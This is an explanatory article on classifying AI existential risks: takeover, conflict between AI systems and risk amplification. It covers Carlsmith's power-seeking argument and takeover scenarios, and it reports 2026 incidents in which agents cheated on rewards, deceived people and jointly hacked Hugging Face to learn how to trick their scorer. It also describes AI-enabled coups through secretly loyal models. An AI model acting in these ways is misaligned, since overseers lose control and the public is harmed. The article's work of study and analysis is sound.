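# Classifying existential risks from AI: takeover, conflict between AI systems, and risk amplification

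## What an existential risk is, and the three-part division of AI risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom probably introduced the term in this sense in 2002, and researchers have since applied it to asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). People worried about machines long before the term existed. As Vold and Harris recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control.

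Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about the form it would take. One common division has three categories. In a takeover, AI systems, or people using them, gain control that the rest of humanity cannot take back. In a conflict between AI systems, powerful systems fight, threaten each other or fail to reach an agreement, which harms bystanders as well as the systems involved. In risk amplification, AI raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe that could also happen without it, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

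### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's "potential for desirable future development". He arrives at this definition by rating risks on two scales, scope and severity. Scope is the number of people harmed, from one person to all, or almost all, future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable harm to "crushing" harm, meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are at the far end of both scales.

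A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. For Vold and Harris, perhaps the clearest example of an existential risk is an asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The Spanish flu was catastrophic but not existential. It was among the worst disasters of the last century, yet Bostrom points out that it barely shows on a graph of world population.

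The usual reason for drawing the line there, rather than at some number of deaths, comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because the surviving 1% could start again, civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

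That argument depends on a contested view of value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) notes that the argument's conclusion follows quite naturally if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The conclusion is much less clear on views that tie the badness of an outcome to the particular people it harms, or that put relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness. She adds that even people who do not regard extinction as an enormous loss are likely to find the wider concept useful, since they would still count a permanent worldwide tyranny as a disaster on this scale.

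Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity gets stuck. The three kinds are a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), and a world in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord illustrated collapse with a catastrophe that ruins the environment so thoroughly that people live as foragers forever, and dystopia with a totalitarian regime that gains global power and enslaves everyone else.

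Ord divides dystopias again, by how many of the people living in one want it, and the division matters for AI because each kind has an AI version. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains them with examples:

- **Enforced dystopia.** Some people want it and impose it on the others. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard picture.
- **Undesired dystopia.** Nobody wants it, and nobody can leave it alone. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen hates the system and keeps it going out of fear of the rest.
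- **Desired dystopia.** Most inhabitants are content with a world that has lost most of its value. Bostrom imagines a technologically dazzling society that has handed everything over to digital minds without consciousness, so that nobody is left whose welfare counts.

An existential catastrophe defined by lost potential need not look like a catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord counts a world permanently locked into its present state as an existential catastrophe, if the potential it gave up was large enough. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, concludes that humanity could lose its potential slowly or without anyone noticing. The post also proposes a small change to Ord's definition, replacing the destruction of humanity's potential with the destruction of "the vast majority" of it, since Ord plainly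 means to include cases in which a little remains.

The other difficulty is permanence. Greaves observes that if a regime armed with AI took over the world tomorrow, nobody could be certain that it would last, or therefore that an existential catastrophe had occurred. She therefore leans towards defining the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which people can estimate at the time. She also argues that the replacement of humans by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as humans. According to Vold and Harris, most scholars agree that a risk is existential if it would cause human extinction, and discussions of AI usually use the word in that plainer sense. Still, Greaves's arguments suggest that calling an AI takeover an existential catastrophe requires an argument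 about what would happen afterwards.

### Sources of risk and risk factors

A source of existential risk is something that could itself destroy humanity's potential, such as an asteroid or an engineered pathogen. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely without itself destroying that potential. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He roughly estimates that if we could be sure no such war would happen this century, total existential risk would fall by about a tenth, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He has also named mass unemployment caused by AI as a possible risk factor. It would kill nobody by itself, but frightened governments and opportunistic politicians might respond with policies that left the world less able to handle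 other threats.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, argues that there is hardly any distinction between existential risks ("x-risks") and the factors that raise them. If war makes a deadly pandemic more likely, then by the rules of probability, learning that a pandemic has happened also makes it more likely that there was a war, so either could be called the factor. The probability reasoning is correct, but the distinction depends on which event directly causes the catastrophe and which one helps bring that event about. The post's example of climate change is a stronger objection, because climate change could end complex societies directly and could also leave them more vulnerable to other threats. The same thing can therefore be both a source of existential risk and a risk factor.

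### Clarke's four branches

Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a short post from August 2022, is the best-known attempt to sort existential risks from AI by cause. It uses the distinction between sources and factors to organise the risks, and includes a tree diagram with four branches.

The first category is misaligned power-seeking AI. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The worry is that highly capable systems would have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with nearly any goal, and that humanity would be permanently disempowered. Clarke calls this the most discussed source of AI risk.

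The next branch is AI that worsens other sources of existential risk, which are either technologies that cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse, or dystopias. Among the technologies, AI could make it easier to design or synthesise dangerous pathogens with little expertise, or make nuclear war more likely by helping a state find and destroy launch sites that its rival had thought secure. The dystopias take three forms, which Clarke matches to Ord's kinds. Stable totalitarianism, in which a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else, is an enforced dystopia. Value erosion is an undesired dystopia, in which competition increasingly shapes the future until humanity is powerless, though it never explicitly lost control to any AI system. The "lame" future is a desired dystopia, in which people use AI to lock in certain values, voting mechanisms or forms of government for a very long time,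 and the choices turn out to be poor.

A separate branch covers the risk factors that AI makes worse, of which Clarke lists two. AI could make war more likely or more severe through new weapons, through automated military decisions that escalate faster than anyone intended, or by making it harder for states to explain their military decisions, which would allow them to act more aggressively. AI could also degrade what he calls epistemic processes, the ways societies produce information and decide what to believe. Interest groups could use AI persuasion tools, personalised media could split the public into communities that no longer share facts, and awareness of these problems could lower trust in all sources, including reliable ones.

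The last branch is s-risks from conflict between powerful AI systems. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In Clarke's example, if it becomes possible to create digital people who can suffer, an AI system with no interest in cruelty might still threaten to create such people so that it can extract a concession from someone who cares about them.

Clarke called the post a "quick attempt" that he did not find fully satisfying, and invited improvements. The most substantial proposal came from a commenter, Mauricio, who suggested changing the two middle branches by grouping the three dystopias as "long-term AI misuse" and moving dangerous technology to the risk factors. Clarke agreed with most of this but defended his placement of dangerous technology. He had meant that category to cover cases where the technology is the source of the risk, such as a pathogen that kills everyone,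 though he granted that the boundary is fuzzy.

The boundary between risk factors and sources is fuzzy. According to a note in the original post, a war that AI helped to start is a risk factor if it only sours international cooperation, but a source if it is severe enough to cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse. The war's classification therefore depends on how it ends, which nobody can know beforehand. This is a good reason to merge the two categories into one, called amplification. In both, AI adds to a danger that would exist anyway, and they differ only in how many steps separate AI's contribution from the catastrophe. Merging them loses some information, because screening orders for dangerous DNA is very different work from trying to prevent a war, so it remains useful to distinguish direct from indirect amplification within the merged category.

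Not all of the dystopias fit there. Stable totalitarianism belongs with takeover if takeover includes control by people who use AI. Value erosion belongs beside it, as a loss of human influence without anyone seizing power, usually called gradual disempowerment. The "lame" future doesn't fit any of the three categories well. Amplification is the closest, since humanity could lock in bad values without AI, but with more difficulty.

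The conflict branch needs widening as well. Clarke sorts his other branches by cause, but here he adds a particular outcome, astronomical suffering (s-risk). War between AI systems could also kill everyone. Sinan Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) summarises the branch as conflict between powerful AI systems, without mentioning s-risks. The three-part division uses this broader reading.

### Sorting a scenario

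Three questions are enough to place most scenarios.

1. Who holds power at the end? If the answer is AI systems, or a small group using them, and the rest of humanity cannot take that power back, the scenario is a takeover.
2. Did the harm come from AI systems acting against each other? If so, it is a conflict between AI systems.
3. Could the hazard exist without AI? If it could, and AI only made it likelier or worse, it is amplification.

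If a government used AI to watch every citizen and run its police and army, so that no revolt could succeed and no official could defect, a small group would hold power permanently. This would be a takeover. Mauricio's comment on Clarke's post answers the possible objection that the case is really amplification because totalitarian states existed long before AI. He grants that authoritarian rule has plenty of precedents, but argues that *extremely* stable authoritarian rule does not seem very plausible without AI, and that the permanence makes the case existential.

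Suppose two AI systems act for rival powers. One threatens to create vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless the other gives way. The other refuses, and the first carries out its threat, perhaps with no gain to either side. This is a case of conflict because the harm came from the systems' dealings with each other.

In a third scenario, a few people with little training use an AI system to help them design a pathogen that kills most of humanity, and the survivors never rebuild. This is risk amplification because engineered pathogens are possible without AI, nobody holds power at the end, and no AI system acted against another.

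These cases were constructed to be easy to classify. But an AI system that released a pathogen in order to seize control would fall into two of the categories at once, so adding up the categories' probabilities would count that case twice.

Classifying risks helps people find scenarios they have missed. Arda describes making a taxonomy as collecting known risks, putting them in order and then checking for gaps. A scenario that fits no category, like the "lame" future, is a sign of a gap. Classification also helps people compare probabilities. Clarke wrote his post because people disagreed widely about which sources of AI risk matter most. Such disagreements are hard to locate or settle when one person's estimate of "AI risk" covers only takeover and another's includes pandemics.

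Classification also affects what people work on. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord complained that people concerned with existential risk tend to admire anyone who works on asteroids and overlook those who try to ease tension between the United States and China, although he estimates that asteroids pose far less risk. Counting risk factors, such as that tension, corrects this. He also worried about the opposite mistake, because almost any good cause, such as better education, lowers existential risk a little, and people who once worked on specific, neglected dangers could drift into doing good in general under the same label.

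## Takeover by AI systems

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report splits the worry about misaligned power-seeking, the first of Clarke's branches, into six premises and gives a probability for each. The premises concern AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge, and don't cover people using AI to seize power or a slow loss of human influence.

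### Why a capable system might seek power

The argument applies to what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain by having power over people and its surroundings. A chess program is not an APS system however well it plays, because it models only the board.

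Many kinds of misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms. The harm is limited to town B. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to find a better way to supply town A, or resists engineers' attempts to take it off the grid. It would then be gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend.

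He expects systems with flawed objectives to do this by default, because power helps with almost any objective. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, listed five of these intermediate goals: staying in existence, preventing changes to one's objectives, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A system that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to win at poker would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off.

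An OpenAI experiment shows a simple case of AI systems seeking control of resources as a means to another goal. Researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could use them to get over the hiders' walls. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because the environment was very simple, it isn't clear how much the agents planned, and the researchers seem to have wanted to see whether tool use would emerge.

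One objection is that humans also plan strategically, yet most do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that their circumstances explain much of this. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People are constrained by laws, their consciences, and others of roughly equal ability. A system far more capable than everyone around it might gain power easily.

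Other critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, attribute the human appetite for power to evolution, which AI systems did not go through. But the argument for takeover risk relies on power being useful, not on an inborn appetite for it. A stronger version of the objection is that developers can train AI systems not to seek power, whereas evolution was never directed at preventing it. Carlsmith accepts that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and that training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, even when their objectives are flawed. He doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking something that its own model of the world represents. Much of the disagreement about takeover concerns how reliably training can prevent power-seeking.

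### Deployment and the loss of control

An unsafe system that stays under control in a laboratory cannot take over the world, so the argument must also include a reason why someone would release one. Normally people don't use products that fail badly. Carlsmith points out that if nobody can build a cleaning robot that reliably avoids killing the cat, we should expect few cleaning robots to be in use and few cats to be killed. Companies also lose money when their products fail. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

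The systems to worry about are the ones that work well enough for people to want to use them. A developer might release such a system by mistake because it behaved well in tests that did not resemble the outside world. The system might also behave well only while people are testing it, which requires it to recognise whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability, called situational awareness, as a separate precondition of its argument.

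A developer might also knowingly accept the danger. The developer gets the profit or military advantage from releasing the system, while everyone shares the risk, much as with carbon emissions. Competition adds pressure, because a rival can get ahead while a developer works on safety. As more organisations become able to build such systems, one of them is also more likely to be reckless. Carlsmith doesn't treat any of this as inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first, and regulation and legal liability may explain why their safety standards have not collapsed.

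The failures would then have to continue until people could no longer reverse them. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the problem, so a takeover would require an inadequate response to them. Developers might fix each visible failure without solving the underlying problem. If safe methods make systems slower or less capable, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. A system with long-term goals also has reason to behave well for years after its release, until the benefits of open defiance outweigh the risk of correction. By then it might have made too many copies of itself for people to remove without shutting down the internet. People might try to share power with such systems, but Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire at that point and might not be stable.

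### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, given that all the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate for the whole sequence.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
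| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit the six steps exactly. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not give new probabilities for the separate steps.

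Because the probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total, to about 2.6%. Only the two steps at 40% can double without exceeding 100%. Doubling the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones raises the total to about 10%, as does doubling the probability that trillion-dollar damage grows into permanent disempowerment. Doubling both gives about 21%. Making the first step certain raises the total only to 7.9%. The steps that affect the total most are thus the ones with the least past experience to draw on. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

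Some critics think this method biases the estimate downward. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100%, so each added step lowers the product. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but splitting each step in two and assigning 90% to every part gives 28%, although nothing about the world has changed. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. If unsafe AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, developers and governments would evidently have handled the problem badly, and the next failure should look more likely than it does today. Small errors compound. If the probabilities of the three steps from the difficulty of building safe systems to permanent disempowerment should each be ten percentage points higher, the total is 9.3% instead of 5.1%.

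Carlsmith discusses this bias and replies that an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He says this is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also describes the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, since power-seeking systems could cause a catastrophe without satisfying every premise. For example, an unsafe system might escape during testing without anyone deciding to deploy it.

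### One system or many, fast or slow

In the best-known takeover scenario, a single system improves its own abilities so quickly that no rival can oppose it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith deliberately made his argument depend less on very rapid progress and on one actor dominating the world. His premises concern the total damage and loss of power caused by all misaligned systems, so a takeover by many systems over many years would also satisfy them.

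The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a takeover of that kind in the second part of his essay *What failure looks like*. Training selects systems that perform well, and some may perform well because doing so earns them influence. Developers remove the ones that visibly misbehave, which leaves those that hide it better. Companies and governments hand more and more work to these systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack changes the conditions in which good behaviour earned them influence, and some of the systems stop cooperating. Their failure worsens the disruption, which leads more systems to stop cooperating, until people can no longer run the institutions they depend on without AI. No single system needs to have planned this. Carlsmith cites the scenario as an example of a catastrophe that no single system or deployment decision would have caused.

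A fast takeover may come with few warning shots or none. A slow one would come with many, so it would succeed only if people ignored them, misread them or failed to agree on a response. The number of systems matters less than it may seem, because copies of one model, or similarly trained models, would probably share the same flaws. Thousands of separate agents could therefore fail for the same reason at the same time. Whether separate systems would also cooperate against humans belongs under conflict between AI systems, since it concerns how they deal with each other. One of many rival systems could also become dominant if it improved much faster than the rest.

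### Evidence from tests and incidents

By 2026, the argument rested on evidence from real AI systems as well as thought experiments. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for results, and an agent can get the reward by cheating. According to a summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, cheating occurred in at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Of the 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour that METR analysed, about 25 involved deception, and five involved actions that could have fooled users even on a closer look. These findings show that training can produce behaviour that developers do not want, although cheating on a task is still far from trying to gain power.

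The most serious incident on record happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on their ability to hack software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days in total at OpenAI. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

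Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests, but they had already found a general way to cheat. They believed, however, that the automatic scorer would reject a result if it detected the cheating. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

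This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Breaking into another company's systems had no value to the agents in itself, but it helped them get a good score. The behavior fits Bostrom's list less neatly. That list begins with staying in existence, but Cotra reports that agents often pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, and that several ended their runs early to obtain information for the others. Carlsmith had suggested in a footnote that a system might have reason to protect copies of itself or other agents with similar objectives. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

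OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrow scope. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour almost exclusively from 7 to 13 July, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. One commenter on the report objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations, which would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Nobody outside the company has settled that question. It matters for the takeover argument because developers can change a few badly designed training runs, but the problem is much harder if ordinary training for results caused the misbehaviour.

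Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous cyberattacks by their models in 2026, according to *What are the top threats posed by AI*, an ABC News article published by The Pulse of NH. The companies had given those models internet access, either on purpose or by mistake. In all the incidents, including OpenAI's, the developers had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do.

The incidents are much stronger evidence for some of the six steps than for others. They support the claim that capable planning systems are feasible, since hacking is one of the skills in Carlsmith's definition and the agents sustained joint projects for days. They do not show that the agents could outperform the best humans. The companies' investment in such agents is evidence of strong incentives to build them. Treating both the feasibility and incentive steps as certain, and keeping Carlsmith's other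 numbers, gives an overall probability of about 10%.

The incidents provide real but partial evidence that safe systems are difficult to build. The agents' goals plainly differed from what their developers intended, but safeguards had been removed for the tests, so the results are weaker evidence about the products that companies sell. The agents also sought access that nobody had given them. This is the kind of behaviour described in the fourth step, but the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. No incident has tested whether humans could regain control from systems trying to keep it, and Cotra notes that these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy or to plan for the long term. The incidents also do not show whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

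Cotra nevertheless wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. She describes a possible route from there to a takeover, in which the hidden agents recruit newer and more capable models, the company hands more of its work to them, and they come to control the development of later systems. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems entirely. Her six-month forecast covers only the first stage, and she gives no comparable evidence for the later ones, which would turn a serious security breach into a takeover.

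The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents did some of these things for a few days while trying to get a test score.

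### Christiano's estimate

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, he argued that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. These figures imply that the annual risk rises to an average of about 6% in the second and third years, since a constant 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years.

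He gave two main reasons. The first is that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Those systems would then build better AI researchers, which would build still better ones. He considers the evidence very uncertain, but thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He expects the resulting systems would be superintelligent.

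The second reason is that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. Researchers have long suspected that this could lead agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks. Christiano takes the recent incidents as evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. He expects that humans would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment methods, and that most people could die as a result. He cautioned that the numbers are his subjective beliefs and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

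The difference between Christiano's 15% in three years and Carlsmith's original 5% in about five decades comes largely from different assumptions about the speed of progress. Carlsmith designed his argument not to require an explosion in AI capabilities, while Christiano's near-term figure depends heavily on one. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that the feasibility of the self-improvement loop is very uncertain. Someone who shares that doubt could reasonably accept much of Christiano's account of misalignment but give a lower probability for the next three years.

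Other prominent estimates are for human extinction, a narrower outcome than permanent loss of control, so they cannot be averaged with Christiano's or Carlsmith's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. These figures are also not independent measurements. Carlsmith observed that the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that this probably influences his own judgement.

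### The chain of assumptions

Sceptics responded to the warnings of autumn 2026 by pointing out how much would have to happen first. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying, "We are very far away." He said he would worry far more about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI doing so. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Daryl Flack of the security company Avella warned against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that AI systems are about to operate at scale beyond human control. Mark Molyneux of the technology company Commvault stressed physical barriers, saying that an agent cannot launch a nuclear weapon just by deciding to. A RAND Corporation researcher argued in Scientific American that an AI would need several capabilities at once to cause extinction, although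 he considered an AI with all of them plausible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out such a chain in five steps. Dangerous activity by AI must have serious effects in the real world, those effects must spread widely, attempts to intervene must fail, the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation, and then survival or recovery must fail. Each step needs separate evidence. Extinction is especially hard to establish because people live in many places under very different conditions, and some could adapt.

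That objection is strong against confident forecasts of extinction but weaker against the takeover argument. Carlsmith's premises require nearly all humans to lose power permanently, which could happen while they are still alive. A community on a remote island might survive a takeover but be unable to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome that could happen without any sudden disaster.

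The number of steps doesn't by itself make the risk negligible either. A sceptic could bring the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities down to one in a thousand by giving them an average of about 32% each, or by keeping his other estimates and cutting the probability that trillion-dollar damage leads to permanent disempowerment from 40% to below 1%. There might be good reasons for such a cut, but they would have to concern that step itself. There may also be more than one route to takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that route but leaves other routes open.

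Molyneux's physical barriers are a better reason for a low estimate. They bear directly on the step from large-scale damage to permanent loss of control, and they are strong for nuclear weapons. But they protect people only as long as people maintain them. In Cotra's scenario, the AI systems need not break through most of the barriers, because companies and governments have already handed them the work. Flack's warning also applies to Cotra's claim that the July incident was more than halfway to a takeover, since nobody has measured how far a hacked company is from a disempowered world. It applies less well to the incident itself, which began in a test but reached a real company outside it.

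Etzioni's objection is about timing, and it affects Christiano's estimate much more than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and already includes a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by then. Someone who thinks such systems are 20 years away can accept his calculation unchanged, but would have to reject nearly all of Christiano's 15%, because it covers only three years and depends on AI systems taking over AI research within that time.

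## Takeover by people using AI, and gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could also lose control permanently without any AI system seeking power for itself. A small group of people could use obedient AI systems to seize power, or AI could replace people in so many roles that they slowly lose all influence over the world. Preventing the kind of takeover Carlsmith describes would not rule out either scenario.

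### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to seize or hold a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove this check, even in established democracies. The systems they describe would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond what AI could do when they wrote. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use such systems. In the scenarios the report considers most plausible, these leaders don't set out to stage a coup but begin by seeking much more moderate amounts of power.

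The simplest route to takeover is an AI workforce that openly obeys one person. Suppose a country buys robots to replace its soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers hurriedly train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some cases the robots will then carry out an illegal order. Careful drafting of the robots' instructions would help, but legality is hard to judge in a constitutional crisis, when courts, parliament and president may all claim to have the law on their side. A ruler could also feed the robots false information. Human soldiers can be fooled too, but they don't all make the same mistake at once, as thousands of copies of one system might.

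A subtler route is to use AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the institution using them while working for someone else. The chief executive of an AI company that had replaced its researchers with AI could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass the loyalty to its successors, until armies and ministries were using secretly loyal systems. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether a hidden aim could survive several generations of development and military testing. Methods for detecting secret loyalties should also improve, but Davidson and colleagues worry that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were checking, or would not get to see how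 it trained its models.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems did as much with each calculation as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker, so together they could do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development, so the low estimate is a quarter of the world's research staff and the high one is 2,500 times as many. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient once it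 speeds up AI research. The lower end would still give whoever controlled the company enormous power, but rivals could hope to match it.

A small group with such a workforce could design new weapons without employees who might alert the public, or hack the army's existing robots. It would not have to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

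### Whether the new regime would last

Most coups are not existential catastrophes, because regimes fall and other countries remain free. Davidson and colleagues argue that an AI-enabled coup could be different. The new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems, leaving nobody able to betray the regime. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, that country might come to dominate all the others. The ruler could also leave AI systems to pursue the regime's goals indefinitely. Global dominance matters most, because Davidson and colleagues accept that other states could prevent a regime from becoming permanent if it ruled only one country, unless they had signed equally permanent treaties not to interfere.

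Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, is more doubtful about lasting totalitarianism. Martin covers catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI and leaves out those in which AI acts against its operators. He rates global totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarian rule seems more likely. He worries most about war, which he rates high in severity and moderate in plausibility, because new technologies have often proved destructive through war and AI could raise the stakes of great-power rivalry. He also describes "decay", in which AI leaves civilisation more fragile through unemployment, misinformation or the spread of weapons. He considers decay highly plausible but mostly less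 severe, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe.

Martin says his scores reflect initial intuition and judgement, not rigorous evidence. The survey of researchers that prompted his work is not much stronger evidence. Respondents' median answers assigned around 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios combined, with half of that going to "other", and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7.

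The rarity of totalitarian states is a weaker argument against the coup scenario than it looks, because every past regime needed people to run it and AI might remove that need. The rarity does count against any forecast that assumes many leaders would attempt a coup, but Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many would. Some of Martin's scenarios don't need a would-be tyrant. A government might introduce mass surveillance for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from using dangerous AI, and then never give it up.

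### Where AI-enabled coups belong

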